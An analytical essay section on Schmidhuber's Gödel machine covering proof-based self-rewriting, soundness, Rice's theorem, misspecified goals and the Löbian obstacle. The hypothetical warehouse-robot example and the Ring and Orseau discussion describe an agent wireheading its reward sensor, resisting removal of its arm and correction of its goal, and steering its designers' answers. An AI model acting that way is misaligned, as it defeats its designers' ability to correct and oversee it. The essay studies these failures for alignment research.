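In the example with programs X and Y, the searcher would find Y early enough for the default branch to earn 800 units. If the same machine had a slower searcher that would find Y only near the end of the machine's life, the default branch would earn 400 units. X would still earn 500, so installing it would become globally optimal. A worse searcher makes it easier for a mediocre rewrite to count as optimal. Schmidhuber acknowledges that the theorem expresses optimality relative to whichever initial proof searcher the designers choose.

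The axioms have a similar effect, because the initial software runs a later switchprog only if A proves it useful. Weakening A can therefore remove Y from the default branch. The time left also matters, since a program that takes ten steps to load may be worth installing with 900 steps left but is useless with nine.

The claim is weaker still when the outcome depends on chance, because the utility of waiting is an average. Suppose the environment gives the searcher a one in ten chance of finding a program worth 2,000 units, and the machine otherwise gets 200. Waiting is then worth 380 units on average. Installing X, which yields 500 units, is therefore globally optimal, even though the machine would have done four times as well by waiting in one future out of ten.

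So Schmidhuber's theorem does not guarantee the best possible program. Some problems have no best program. Manuel Blum's speed-up theorem, which Schmidhuber cites among the limits of his design, describes computable problems where, for every program, there is another that is much faster on all but finitely many inputs.

The theorem also does not promise that the machine will ever improve. It covers only the rewrites the machine makes, so it holds trivially if there are none. If designers deleted every reward axiom from a consistent A, the machine could prove no target theorem, and Theorem 4.1 would still be true of it. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that an automatic gate for updates never accepts a bad one if it rejects everything. The phrase "no local maxima!" in Schmidhuber's abstract therefore needs careful reading. The theorem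 rules out settling for a rewrite when waiting was worth more, but a machine can still be stuck with a poor initial program because it finds no proof.

### Whether consistency is enough

Step 3 of the proof moves from "(2) is false" to "A does not prove (2)". That inference requires A to be sound, at least for target theorems. Consistency guarantees only that A does not prove both (2) and its negation. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), a preprint that adapts Theorem 4.1 to another self-modifying design, makes the same inference. It states in its proof, without argument, that consistency "turns the proof into a true utility comparison".

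Consistency is enough if A can refute the target theorem whenever the theorem is false. To isolate the mathematical point, suppose that A correctly describes the machine and its environment by defining the programs that run them. (Axioms that are false of the real environment raise a separate problem.)

If the machine runs for a specified number of steps and its environment is a known program, both utilities can be computed by a finite calculation, and A can prove the results. So if (2) is false, A proves its negation and, if consistent, cannot also prove (2). The same holds for an environment involving chance if it has finitely many possible futures, each with a specified rational probability.

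Even with an endless lifetime, proofs of some target theorems can be trusted. Suppose u is 1 if the machine never sends a certain forbidden output and 0 if it ever does. The initial software will send it at step 500, before any other switchprog could replace it, so the default branch has utility 0. Target theorem (2) then amounts to the claim that the machine will never send the output after the switch. This is a universal statement, and a consistent theory with basic arithmetic proves no false universal statements, so a proof of (2) is trustworthy here too.

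The argument fails when utility depends on whether something eventually happens. An invented example uses the earlier consistent but unsound theory, which adds to Peano arithmetic (PA) the axiom that PA is inconsistent. A consists of this theory and definitions of the machine and its environment, and the machine has an endless life and unlimited storage. At step 60 it must choose between two offers. One yields 1 unit at once and nothing afterwards. The other is a bet that yields 10 units if the machine ever produces a proof of 0 = 1 in PA. The initial software takes the single unit, and no other switchprog could be ready in time to change that. The present switchprog, starting after step 50, would take the bet and then check one number after another to see whether it codes such a proof.

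A proves that some number encodes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA. It therefore proves that the search for such a number will succeed, and that switching is worth 10 units while the default branch is worth 1. The target theorem follows, and the machine switches. But if PA is consistent, no such number exists, so the machine searches forever and gets no utility. Theorem 4.1 is therefore false as worded, because A is consistent and u is formalisable, yet the proved rewrite is worse than waiting.

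The machine would not discover the error through experience, because however many numbers it has checked, its observations remain compatible with A, which still implies that some larger number will succeed. A deadline of, say, a million steps would remove the problem. A could then prove by direct calculation that the search fails within that time, so if A is consistent, it could not also prove that the search succeeds.

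Replacing "consistent" with "sound" in the theorem repairs it, as does requiring soundness for target theorems only. The proof then needs only the observation that (2) is true because A proves it. Moser and colleagues include soundness in their description of the Gödel machine as a gate that accepts an update only with a certificate checked by "a fixed sound proof system". The change makes little difference to designers who choose axioms because they believe them. Most of Schmidhuber's examples also have a limited lifetime, but he allows its length to be unknown, and without a stated bound the calculation that refutes a false target theorem may not be available. Soundness is still a stronger assumption than consistency, and the machine's proof instructions do not guarantee it. They ensure that every theorem follows from the axioms, but not that the axioms are true.

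### Undecidability and Rice's theorem

Even with a sound A, there may be useful rewrites that the machine cannot prove useful. Critics often cite Rice's theorem, which concerns properties of what programs compute rather than how they are written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property.

The reason is Alan Turing's result that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts. Suppose a test could determine whether any program eventually outputs 1. Given any program Z, one could write a new program that runs Z and then outputs 1. Applying the test to this new program would reveal whether Z halts, which is impossible in general.

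*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) uses Rice's theorem to argue against searching the space of programs for a self-improving one. It takes the theorem to mean that no test can tell whether an arbitrarily chosen program has a property such as being very intelligent. The theorem only rules out a single method that gives the right answer for all programs, so this reading is too strong if it means that individual programs can't be tested. For example, a program consisting of the single instruction "output 1" clearly outputs 1. A Gödel machine doesn't need a method that works for all programs, because it checks whether a proof is valid, which is decidable, and leaves its software unchanged when it has no proof.

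Schmidhuber replies that the machine ignores improvements whose usefulness is undecidable but can still exploit those it can prove useful. He grants that by the extreme standard of Rice's theorem "only trivial improvements of a given strategy may be provably useful". He answers that much of computer science consists of results that are trivial by that standard but valuable by any other. He adds that Rice's theorem deals with infinite domains, whereas a typical Gödel machine faces a limited number of events in a limited lifetime.

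Moser and colleagues show how a gate of this kind can reject a real improvement. In their model, a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise. An update is an improvement if it raises the score. They construct a candidate that runs the gate on itself, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. A gate that always reaches a verdict and never accepts a bad update must reject this candidate, and so misses a real improvement.

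A gate that relies on proofs misses infinitely many true improvements. A procedure can list every update that has a proof, but none can list every true improvement, because the old program may score 0 by running forever, and running it for a finite time can't confirm that it never stops. If the gate missed only finitely many improvements, adding them to the list of proved updates would give a complete list, which is impossible.

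These results rely on programs that can run without limit, and Moser and colleagues confirm that a limit changes the situation. If a score counts only what happens within a fixed number of steps, and there are finitely many candidates, a gate can simulate them all and find an improvement whenever there is one. This only partly supports Schmidhuber's remark about limited lifetimes, because the simulation takes longer than the behaviour it evaluates. A machine with 900 steps left would need at least 18,000 to simulate the rest of its life for 20 candidates. Schmidhuber similarly observes, when comparing his design with ordinary program search, that a naive test of one lifelong strategy would use up the whole life. A finite life makes the comparison decidable in principle, but the machine still depends on finding a proof that is much shorter than the simulation.

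Gumbau Mezquita (2026) claims a more serious obstacle in the preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. He represents self-modification as a computable rule that assigns every program a successor, and safety as a property of what a program computes. Assuming, among other things, that the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, he correctly proves from Rice's theorem that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its successor has the same safety status. He then concludes that no algorithm can tell whether the successor of a program already known to be safe will also be safe, and that lasting certificates are possible only for systems that have stopped changing what they compute.

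That conclusion does not follow, and it fails in the preprint's own example. In that example, a program counts as safe if it gives an answer for every input, and the rule produces successors that answer no input except possibly 0, so no successor is safe. An algorithm that always outputs "the successor will be unsafe" is therefore always right for a program known to be safe. Whether the present program is safe remains undecidable in the example, but the conclusion takes that program's safety as given.

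A system can also keep modifying itself and have a proof that it will always be safe. Suppose that a program is safe if it answers 0 to the input 0. Each self-modification adds 1 to the program's answer to the input 1, but if that answer was 7, it also changes the answer to the input 0 from 0 to 1. This constructed rule meets Gumbau Mezquita's conditions because it makes some safe programs unsafe. But a short proof by induction shows that a safe program whose answer to the input 1 starts at 8 will keep changing forever and remain safe. A Gödel machine needs proofs of this sort about particular rewrites. Gumbau Mezquita also discusses systems that must attach a proof of safety before acting. He notes that they cannot take safe actions whose proofs are too complex, a limitation that Schmidhuber accepts.

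Schmidhuber plays this limitation down by arguing that if a rewrite has no proof of usefulness, "humans cannot do much either". That is true only if people insist on a guarantee, and they often act without one. Schmidhuber's own earlier success-story algorithm also acts without proof. It keeps self-modifications that are followed by measurably faster reward and undoes the others, so it can adopt useful changes that nobody can prove useful, at the risk of adopting harmful ones. The green button from the previous section is another example. Pressing it yields 10 units if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and leaving it alone yields 1, so a person who thinks the conjecture has a better than one in ten chance of being true has reason to press. A machine that computes expected utility from the standard axioms of probability cannot use such a judgement, because those axioms give a mathematical statement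 probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false.

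## The objection that the axioms may state the wrong goal

Even if A is sound and every rewrite yields a higher u than waiting, a well-formed u can differ from what the designers wanted. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, raised this objection on a mailing list in October 2004. *A difficulty with AI reflectivity* (Yudkowsky, 2004) quotes and answers his message. Dai was mainly defending the Gödel machine in a dispute over how it could approve a new proof verifier. He added that the axioms might contain bugs that have unintended consequences and that the machine could not fix. For example, someone might define the utility function carelessly, and he did not see how anyone could define it safely for a general AI. He thought that the design inherits this problem from AIXI, which also maximises a reward input, and that Schmidhuber did not seem to address it.

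Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, agreed. He called this "the entire problem of Friendly AI in a nutshell", where "Friendly AI" is his term for AI that is safe for people. He questioned only whether such an AI needs a utility function. He also thought it hardly fair to single out Schmidhuber for an omission common in the field, unless Schmidhuber was planning to build the machine. This defends Schmidhuber's conduct but does not answer the objection. Soares later raised the same worry in general terms in *The Value Learning Problem*, writing that a superintelligent machine will act as programmed and that the formal specification may fit human intentions poorly.

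### Rewards as inputs and goals as states of the world

Designers can write u in terms of either an input inside the machine, as equation (1) does with the reward r(t), or the state of the world outside. A utility function about the world needs terms for the objects in Env that matter and axioms about how those objects behave. Schmidhuber leaves the set of possible environment states open because it depends on the problem, so the designers have to supply these terms and axioms.

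A hypothetical warehouse robot is supposed to send parcels down a chute. A sensor at the mouth of the chute sets bits 17 and 18 to '11' for one step whenever a parcel slides past. The robot needs 20 steps to fetch and send each parcel. It can also press the sensor with its arm, which keeps the bits at '11' for as long as it presses. At time t1, it has 1,000 steps left. The searcher has found a switchprog that takes ten steps to load, erases the rest of the software and then presses the sensor until the end.

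Under the sensor goal, u is 3 units for every step at which the bits read '11', and 0 otherwise. Switching yields 990 steps of pressing, or 2,970 units. Suppose that if the machine does not switch, no later program can start pressing within the next 40 steps, and the present software sends at most two parcels in that time, worth 6 units. The remaining 960 steps yield at most 2,880 units, so not switching is worth at most 2,886. The target theorem is therefore true, and A can prove it if the axioms describe the arm and the sensor. The robot even satisfies Schmidhuber's assumption that only external inputs can change bits 17 and 18, because its arm acts on the sensor from outside and the reading arrives as an ordinary input.

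Under the parcel goal, u is 3 units for every parcel that goes down the chute:

u(s, Env) = Eμ [ 3 × (number of parcels that enter the chute from time to T) | s, Env ]

The pressing program sends no parcels, so switching to it is now worth 0. The present software would send 50 parcels, worth 150 units, so the target theorem is false and a sound A does not prove it.

The parcel goal is closer to what the designers want, but it depends on more axioms. Suppose they add an axiom that the bits read '11' if and only if a parcel is entering the chute. This axiom overlooks the robot's arm, which can also press the sensor. If A also includes the axiom that pressing the sensor produces '11', A implies that 990 parcels will enter the chute while the robot presses. The comparison is again 2,970 against at most 2,886, and the robot switches. To avoid this, the designers have to state only that a parcel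 in the chute produces '11', and add that parcels enter the chute only when the robot puts them there. A goal that refers to the world is therefore protected only as far as the axioms connecting the world to the sensors are true.

### Agents that control their own inputs

Ring and Orseau (2011) examine this kind of tampering in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, using four agents modelled on AIXI that have no limits on computation. Every observation passes through a "delusion box" before reaching the agent. The box runs a program that the agent supplies as part of its action, so the agent can replace any observation with one of its choosing.

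One of the four agents is a reinforcement learner, whose observations include a reward between 0 and 1. It programs the box to output a reward of 1 forever, and it doesn't have to be certain that the box exists to do so. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and let m be the average reward it expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Using the box gives an expected average reward above P. Not using it gives one below P × m + (1 − P), which assumes perfect reward if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − m), if not sooner. If m is 0.5, the threshold is two thirds.

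A goal defined over observations has the same problem. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent has the box produce a short string of observations that satisfies the goal, and their prediction-seeking agent has it produce inputs that are easy to predict. Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box, because it learns nothing from inputs it has written itself. Ring and Orseau conclude that such an agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, but its utility function gives no weight to parcels or anything else people might want from it.

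In a footnote they remark that the Gödel machine would not prevent an agent from using the box. They don't argue the point there, but the warehouse robot illustrates it. The target theorem compares two values of u, and under the sensor goal, pressing the sensor has the higher value. Needing a proof can delay the tampering. If A does not state what happens when the arm touches the sensor, the machine cannot prove that pressing it has the higher value, although its observations and a general axiom about regularities in the environment might later supply the missing premise.

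Schmidhuber anticipates this outcome. He writes that in "certain uninteresting environments" the machine maximises reward by becoming dumb, for instance when the task is to repeat one action that activates a pleasure centre. It may then delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. He attributes this to the task. But a warehouse becomes such an environment once the robot can reach its own reward sensor, and designers can easily overlook that possibility.

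A machine that has taken over its reward input also has a reason to resist interference. In another model, Ring and Orseau let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In a special case of this model, the agent can secure a reward of 1 while its code is intact and gets 0 once the environment has replaced that code with a program that does nothing useful. The optimal reinforcement-learning agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to preserve its code. If the designers of the warehouse robot planned to remove its arm 200 steps after t1, the removal would deprive the robot of up to 2,400 units under the sensor goal. A rewrite that kept the designers away from the arm could therefore count as useful.

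### The "bogus" utility question

Schmidhuber comes closest to answering these worries in his reply about "bogus" utility functions, where he says that the machine must justify any switch to one under its present u. This protects a machine that has the right goal. For instance, a robot with the parcel goal would not switch to the sensor goal, because pressing the sensor sends no parcels.

The rule also allows harmless changes. If the designers bolt a cover over the sensor so that only parcels can reach it, the robot might prove that counting readings is a faster way to count parcels, and adopt the simpler formula.

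The reply does not protect the inputs that u refers to. The pressing program in the warehouse can leave the sensor goal as the designers wrote it and change the readings instead. The function u then assigns a high value to the new readings, so by the formula the reward is not bogus.

The reply also does not help if the present u is wrong. Suppose the designers notice the mistake and offer the robot a switchprog that replaces the sensor goal with the parcel goal. After ten steps for loading, the repaired robot could send 49 parcels, which are worth 147 units under the present u. If the robot declines and starts pressing 40 steps later, it can earn 2,886 units. Even if it never found the pressing program, its existing software would send 50 parcels and earn 150. The target theorem for the repair is false in either case. The rule that blocks bogus goals therefore blocks this correction too,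 which is what Dai meant when he wrote that the machine could not fix its own axioms.

### Utility defined over a learned model

Since the machine will not repair u by itself, the designers have to write a better one at the start. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers giving agents a utility function over environment states. Wireheading means taking control of one's own reward signal. The paper notes that such an agent would not enter a delusion box, but that someone has to specify its utility function by hand. This is difficult if the agent learns about the environment only after the designers switch it on.

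*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) distinguishes three situations by how much the designers know about the environment. Designers who know it completely, as in chess, can define u directly in terms of a finished model, while those who know nothing about it cannot define a utility function over its states. Designers know the physical world only in part, so Hibbard proposes that they write specifications, such as a person's name, address and photographs, which the agent matches to structures in the model it learns. In his view, a reward signal doesn't remove the need for knowledge, because assuming that the signal accurately indicates what the agent should do is already a substantial claim about the environment.

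He tests the idea on an environment with three true-or-false variables, s, r and v. At each step, r takes the previous value of s, and v takes the previous value of r. With probability 0.99, s becomes true if exactly one of r and v was true at the previous step, and false otherwise. With probability 0.01, it takes the opposite value. The agent observes s and v but not r. It can also replace its observations with values it chooses, and this action serves as the delusion box.

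The designers do not know these rules in advance, so they define the goal as matching "the environment variable that is not observed". The agent gets 1 unit whenever its guess equals that variable and 0 otherwise. It learns a model of the environment during a training period. Because the observations repeat in a cycle of seven, which two variables alone cannot explain, the agent includes a third variable, r, in its model. The specification then refers to r.

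Hibbard proves that an agent with this model and this goal will not replace its observations. As long as it watches s, it knows r one step later and can guess correctly every time. If it stops watching, its next guess is still certain to be right, but the one after that is right with probability 0.99, and its accuracy keeps falling until it can do no better than chance. Replacing its observations with false ones would not help it, because its goal concerns r.

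This result depends on the specification matching the right variable in the model. Hibbard acknowledges that the specification may match nothing in the model, or several things, and that a match may change as the agent learns. He assumes that matching algorithms exist and expects designers to write specifications flexible enough for real environments. The model also has to be accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself trying to dry his hair, which is a much simpler failure than wireheading.

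In a Gödel machine, the utility axioms would have to include the matching procedure. These axioms would have to give u a value for every model the machine might learn, including models in which the match fails. A proof comparing two branches would also have to cover how later learning could change the match.

### When the vocabulary turns out to be wrong

The machine may also discover that the world does not contain the things its goal mentions. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent with a goal about temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent replaces classical physics with quantum physics, its new ontology, or model of what exists, may not refer to atoms. The agent then has to translate its goal before it can plan.

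De Blanc proposes a method for models with finitely many states. A map φ assigns to each new state j a probability distribution over the old states i. The utility of a new state is then the average of the old utilities:

Unew(j) = sum over i of φ(i, j) × Uold(i)

To find φ, he introduces a map in the opposite direction and looks for the pair that makes the two models' predictions agree most closely. Translating a new state into the old model, predicting the result of an action there and translating back should give nearly the same result as predicting it in the new model. The same should hold in the other direction, and for the predicted sensor readings. He measures each mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and minimises the total.

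In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and its sensor shows whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc ran a simple search ten times from random starting points and found several local optima. The second column of this table comes from the best map. The last column applies the same map to an invented goal, standing on the second of the four squares.

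| New square | Old square under φ | Utility, goal "right end" | Utility, goal "second square" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

For the right end, the translation agrees with intuition. Under the invented goal, an agent gets half the utility for standing in the middle square. If the designers chose the second square because it has a charging socket, an agent that stands in the middle for three steps scores 1.509 without charging, more than the 1 it would score for one step at the socket. The method uses only the structure of the two models, so it can't take into account the reason for the goal.

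De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and notes that it is too slow for large models. For practical use, he suggests that programmers write the utility function for one ontology they understand and have it translated to a family of others before turning the agent on. This approach would suit a Gödel machine, whose axioms define u from step 1, but it covers only the ontologies in the family.

A Gödel machine would need this preparation more than most agents. Suppose A states that the corridor has four squares and that every move succeeds. The machine starts at the left end and moves right three times, so A implies that the sensor now shows the right end. But the real corridor has five squares, so the machine is on the fourth and the sensor shows neither end. Once state2theorem records that reading, the machine can derive a contradiction, and from that a target theorem for any switchprog. Schmidhuber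 observes that probabilistic axioms avoid some such conflicts, since an event to which A assigns a low probability does not contradict A when it happens. Such axioms would have to leave some probability for a fifth square, and u would have to assign that square a value.

A goal about inputs avoids this difficulty, because the set of possible inputs stays the same when the model changes. De Blanc mentions AIXI as an agent with such a goal but rejects the solution, because builders care about changes in the environment and a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes. The designers must therefore choose between defining the goal in terms of inputs, which stays valid but encourages tampering, and defining it in terms of the environment, which expresses what they want but may fail when the model changes.

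### Leaving the goal uncertain

Another approach is to write down several candidate goals and use evidence to decide between them. Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) proposes an agent with a probability distribution over utility functions. According to the forum post *Value learners & wireheading*, the agent considers every possible future history of its actions and observations. It scores each history by averaging the utility functions, weighted by their probability given that history, and picks the action with the highest expected score.

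*Embedded Agency* (2019) explains why learning a utility function from evidence differs from learning through rewards. A reinforcement-learning agent tries to predict its reward signal, so it can succeed by changing the signal, which is called wireheading. The paper reports that designers can try many ways to prevent this while the agent keeps working against each one, but that the problem disappears for an agent that evaluates plans with its own estimate of the utility function. Designers still have to provide the candidate utility functions and the rule for learning from evidence.

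The designers also have to put the candidate goals on a common scale, and their choice of scale can change what the robot does even if the probabilities stay the same. Suppose the warehouse robot gives the parcel goal a probability of 0.9 and the sensor goal 0.1. Sending 50 parcels is worth 150 units under both goals. Pressing is worth 0 under the parcel goal but 2,970 under the sensor goal, so its expected utility is 297, and the robot presses. If the designers instead divide each goal's values by the best value the robot can reach under that goal, sending parcels scores about 0.905 and pressing scores 0.1, so the robot sends the parcels.

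Uncertainty about its goal gives the robot a reason to ask its designers. On the rescaled version, a reliable answer would let it do the best thing under whichever goal is right, raising its expected score from 0.905 to 1. If asking takes 20 steps, it loses only about 0.02. Standard decision theory covers the value of information about the world but takes an agent's values as settled. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) extend it to agents that can refine their values, and prove more generally that, under broad conditions, pausing to do so has strictly positive expected utility. This argument does not apply to a Gödel machine that holds only the sensor goal, because it has no uncertainty about its goal to reduce.

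Learning can create a new incentive to tamper. On the original scale, the robot can earn 2,970 units if its designers answer "readings" but only 150 if they answer "parcels". An agent that learned correctly would discount an answer it had brought about itself. But if the axioms treat every answer as valid evidence, the robot does better by phrasing the question so that the designers answer "readings". *Embedded Agency* describes a cruder version, in which the agent gives people a drug that makes its job easier. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) works out when agents have motives about which values they learn, and presents an "indifferent" agent that avoids the problem. To use such a design, the utility axioms in A would have to express the indifference, along with the candidate goals and the learning rule. A mistake in any of these would be as hard to correct as a mistake in u,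 because the machine would judge every proposed repair by the axioms that contain the mistake.

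## The objection that the machine cannot trust its own proofs

Even with the right u, a Gödel machine has to prove target theorems about software that will also act on proofs. Designers who believe A is sound can conclude that this software's later rewrites will be worth making, but Löb's theorem generally prevents the machine from making the same argument in A.

### Yudkowsky's claim about a new verifier

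The mailing-list dispute in which Dai defended the Gödel machine began with a message Yudkowsky posted no later than 19 October 2004. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Re: A difficulty with AI reflectivity*, repeated its main claim two days later. He argued that before the machine can switch to a new theorem prover or proof verifier, it must prove that "if the proof-verifier accepts P, then P".

Suppose the new verifier accepts exactly the proofs that are valid in A. To prove that P is true whenever the verifier accepts a proof of P, A would have to prove its own reflection principle, that P is true whenever A proves P. By Löb's theorem, A could prove this for every P only if it already proved every P, including "0 = 1".

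Michael Roy Ames (2004), in another message headed *Re: A difficulty with AI reflectivity*, quotes Yudkowsky's claim, in his first message, that Alfred Tarski relied on Löb's theorem to argue that a language with a truth predicate for its own sentences is inconsistent. Tarski's theorem is in fact about twenty years older than Löb's, but the two are related. A truth predicate would satisfy "True(P) if and only if P" for every P, and a reflection principle is one half of this with Prov in place of True, "if Prov(P), then P".

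Ames doubted that the difficulty mattered outside a Gödel machine. He wrote that people accept a reasonable level of doubt and move on, and that designers could let an AI do the same with as little doubt as they like. He also wanted the AI to check new ideas against the real world. His argument supports building a different machine, because the Gödel machine's check() accepts only complete proofs.

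Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, and Dai both replied that the machine could prove something weaker, for instance that the new verifier accepts the same theorems as the old one. Yudkowsky answered that the target theorem is about utility, and that doing the same thing faster is not always an improvement. If the initial problem solver only presses a button that delivers an electric shock, doubling its speed doubles the shocks. To prove that a faster proof system is useful, the machine would therefore need to assume that the system works, and Yudkowsky did not know how to add that assumption without running into Gödel's and Löb's theorems.

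Yudkowsky's original claim is too strong to cover every Gödel machine. Target theorem (2) does not mention a verifier, and a commenter in the later forum thread *AI reflection problem* points out that the machine replaces its whole source code, not just the verifier. The reflection principle is only one premise a proof of (2) might use. The proof in the lever example did not need it, because the new program deletes the searcher and never acts on a proof again. Yudkowsky was more cautious on 22 October, when he wrote that Gödelian considerations seemed likely to enter proofs about the utility of a theorem prover. At that point, nobody in the exchange had worked out such a proof to see where it would fail.

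### Agents that approve similar agents

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff formalized the problem in 2013. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the forum post announcing their draft, describes agents that approve the construction of highly similar agents with similar goals. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call such agents "tiling" because the pattern repeats.

In the simplest version, a parent agent acts only after proving that its action is safe, and it considers building a child that follows the same rule. By reading the child's code, the parent can establish that the child will act only on proofs of safety. It then has to infer from the existence of such proofs that the child's actions will be safe. If parent and child use the same theory, this inference is an instance of the reflection principle. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

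The parent needs an argument that covers all the child's actions at once. To avoid the inference by proving each action safe individually, the parent would have to predict every action in advance. But the child will make observations that the parent does not yet have, and a child whose every move the parent can predict is hardly more capable than the parent.

The announcement also explains the reason for requiring proofs, which bears on Ames's suggestion. Testing leaves some chance of disaster at each self-modification, and these chances add up. For example, if each rewrite independently carried a one in a thousand risk, a machine would have only a 37% chance of getting through a thousand rewrites. Proofs carry no such risk if the axioms are true. An axiom could still be false, but that danger does not grow with the number of rewrites.

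Yudkowsky did not present the model as realistic. The paper uses first-order logic, a kind of formal logic that represents most environments poorly, although it suits the inside of a computer chip. He also called Schmidhuber's criterion for swapping programs "underspecified", but he did not explain in the announcement what is missing.

### The suggester-verifier agent

Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares of MIRI, as Yudkowsky's institute was later called, raised this obstacle for the Gödel machine itself in a paper. MIRI announced it as a working paper on 6 May in *New paper* (2014), and added eight days later that AGI-14, a conference on artificial general intelligence, had accepted it.

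Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, start from a model by Orseau and Ring in which the agent is part of its environment. Whereas AIXI assumes that its future versions will choose the actions with the highest expected utility, an embedded agent treats its future versions as part of the world, so it has to establish that they will behave well.

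Fallenstein and Soares simplify the model to a single decision. The agent makes one observation o and chooses one action a, and the sets of possible observations and actions are both finite. An action includes the internal state in which it leaves the agent, so rewriting the software and leaving it unchanged both count as actions. EU(o, a) is the expected utility, between 0 and 1, of taking action a after observation o. The agent has a definition of EU in the language of set theory but does not need to calculate its values.

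The agent has three parts. The fallback policy f specifies a default action f(o) for each observation, which could simply be to do nothing. The suggester tries to improve on the default. It can be any program, and nobody has to trust it, because it must supply a proof with each action it proposes. The verifier checks whether the proof is valid in a formal theory T and ends with this target theorem:

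EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, f(o))  (4)

If the proof passes, the agent takes action a. If the suggester reports an error or offers an invalid proof, the agent takes f(o). The inequality is weak, like Schmidhuber's relaxed condition (3).

People who trust T can see that this agent does at least as well as its fallback policy, because it either takes the fallback action or takes one that T proves is at least as good. Fallenstein and Soares want the agent to be able to use the same argument to justify a successor of the same design.

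### How the agent would justify its successor

Suppose action a installs a successor, which will make an observation o′ and respond with the action p′(o′). The successor is also a suggester-verifier agent, with its own theory T′, suggester and fallback policy f′. Let q(o′) be the probability that its observation is o′, and let EU′(o′, a′) be the expected utility if it then does a′. With probability q(∗), the boundary between the agent and its surroundings breaks down, for example because something damages the processor, so that the agent no longer simply observes and acts. The expected utility is then a fixed value EU∗.

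The derivation assumes that T proves two statements about the environment. One is that action a really has the described effect:

EU(o, a) = q(∗) × EU∗ + sum over o′ of q(o′) × EU′(o′, p′(o′))  (5)

The other is that the new fallback policy is no worse than the old one. More exactly, if the agent took action a and the successor then always used its fallback, the result would be at least as good as using the old fallback now:

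q(∗) × EU∗ + sum over o′ of q(o′) × EU′(o′, f′(o′)) ≥ EU(o, f(o))  (6)

The target theorem would follow if T could also prove that the successor always does at least as well as its own fallback:

for all o′, EU′(o′, p′(o′)) ≥ EU′(o′, f′(o′))  (7)

An invented example shows how the three conditions fit together. The agent is a delivery robot whose old fallback action is worth 0.43. After the rewrite, the robot will find its path either clear or blocked, unless it breaks down.

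| Next step | Probability | Utility if the successor uses its fallback | Utility of what the successor does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path clear | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8, after finding a proof |
| Path blocked | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4, the fallback |
| Breakdown | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Expected utility | | 0.44 | 0.62 |

Condition (6) holds because 0.44 is more than 0.43. The present agent needs a guarantee only that any action the successor takes when the path is clear will be worth at least 0.5, not that the successor will find one worth 0.8. If the successor accepted a proof of a false statement and took an action worth 0.1, the rewrite would be worth only 0.2 in total, and the robot should have kept its old fallback.

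To prove (7), Fallenstein and Soares assume that T proves a reflection principle for the successor's theory. For every property φ of numbers, T is to prove:

for all n, if T′ proves φ(n), then φ(n)  (8)

Because there are finitely many observations and actions, numbers can stand for them, and φ can be the statement that an action is at least as good as the successor's fallback. The derivation then takes five steps:

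1. By inspecting the successor's code, T proves that for every observation o′ there are two possibilities. Either the successor found an action with a valid proof, so that T′ proves EU′(o′, p′(o′)) ≥ EU′(o′, f′(o′)), or it uses its fallback.
2. If T′ proves the inequality, the inequality is true by (8).
3. If the successor uses its fallback, the two sides are equal, so the inequality is true as well.
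4. T has therefore proved (7) for all observations.
5. By (7), replacing the successor's fallback actions with its actual ones cannot lower any term of the sum in (6). By (5), the resulting sum is EU(o, a). So EU(o, a) is at least EU(o, f(o)), which is target theorem (4).

The argument doesn't depend on how the new suggester works, so one short proof would cover every possible improvement of the proof searcher. A Gödel machine needs such a proof to replace a slow searcher with a better one. But the whole argument relies on step 2.

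### When both agents use the same theory

The natural choice is for the successor to use the same theory as the present agent, so that T′ is T. Fallenstein and Soares note that a theory can extend ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and contain (8) for itself, referring to itself by the technique Gödel used for his statement G. But this theory is inconsistent, because if φ(n) is the statement "0 = 1", (8) amounts to Con(T), so T would prove its own consistency.

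Löb's theorem gives the same result for the statements the agent cares about, because T would already prove φ(n) for every φ and every n. With the φ from the derivation, T would prove that, after any observation, every action the successor could take is at least as good as the fallback action. Fallenstein and Soares express this by saying that the new fallback policy is the worst of all possible policies.

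This conclusion is absurd, because the designers chose the fallback for its safety. If the delivery robot's fallback is to park, T would prove that driving off a cliff is at least as good as parking. Since (8) covers every φ, T would also prove the reverse for a successor whose fallback is to drive off the cliff. T would then prove that every action is as good as every other, and the verifier would accept anything the suggester proposed. An agent that trusted itself in this way could also put off an important task forever, which Fallenstein and Soares call the procrastination paradox.

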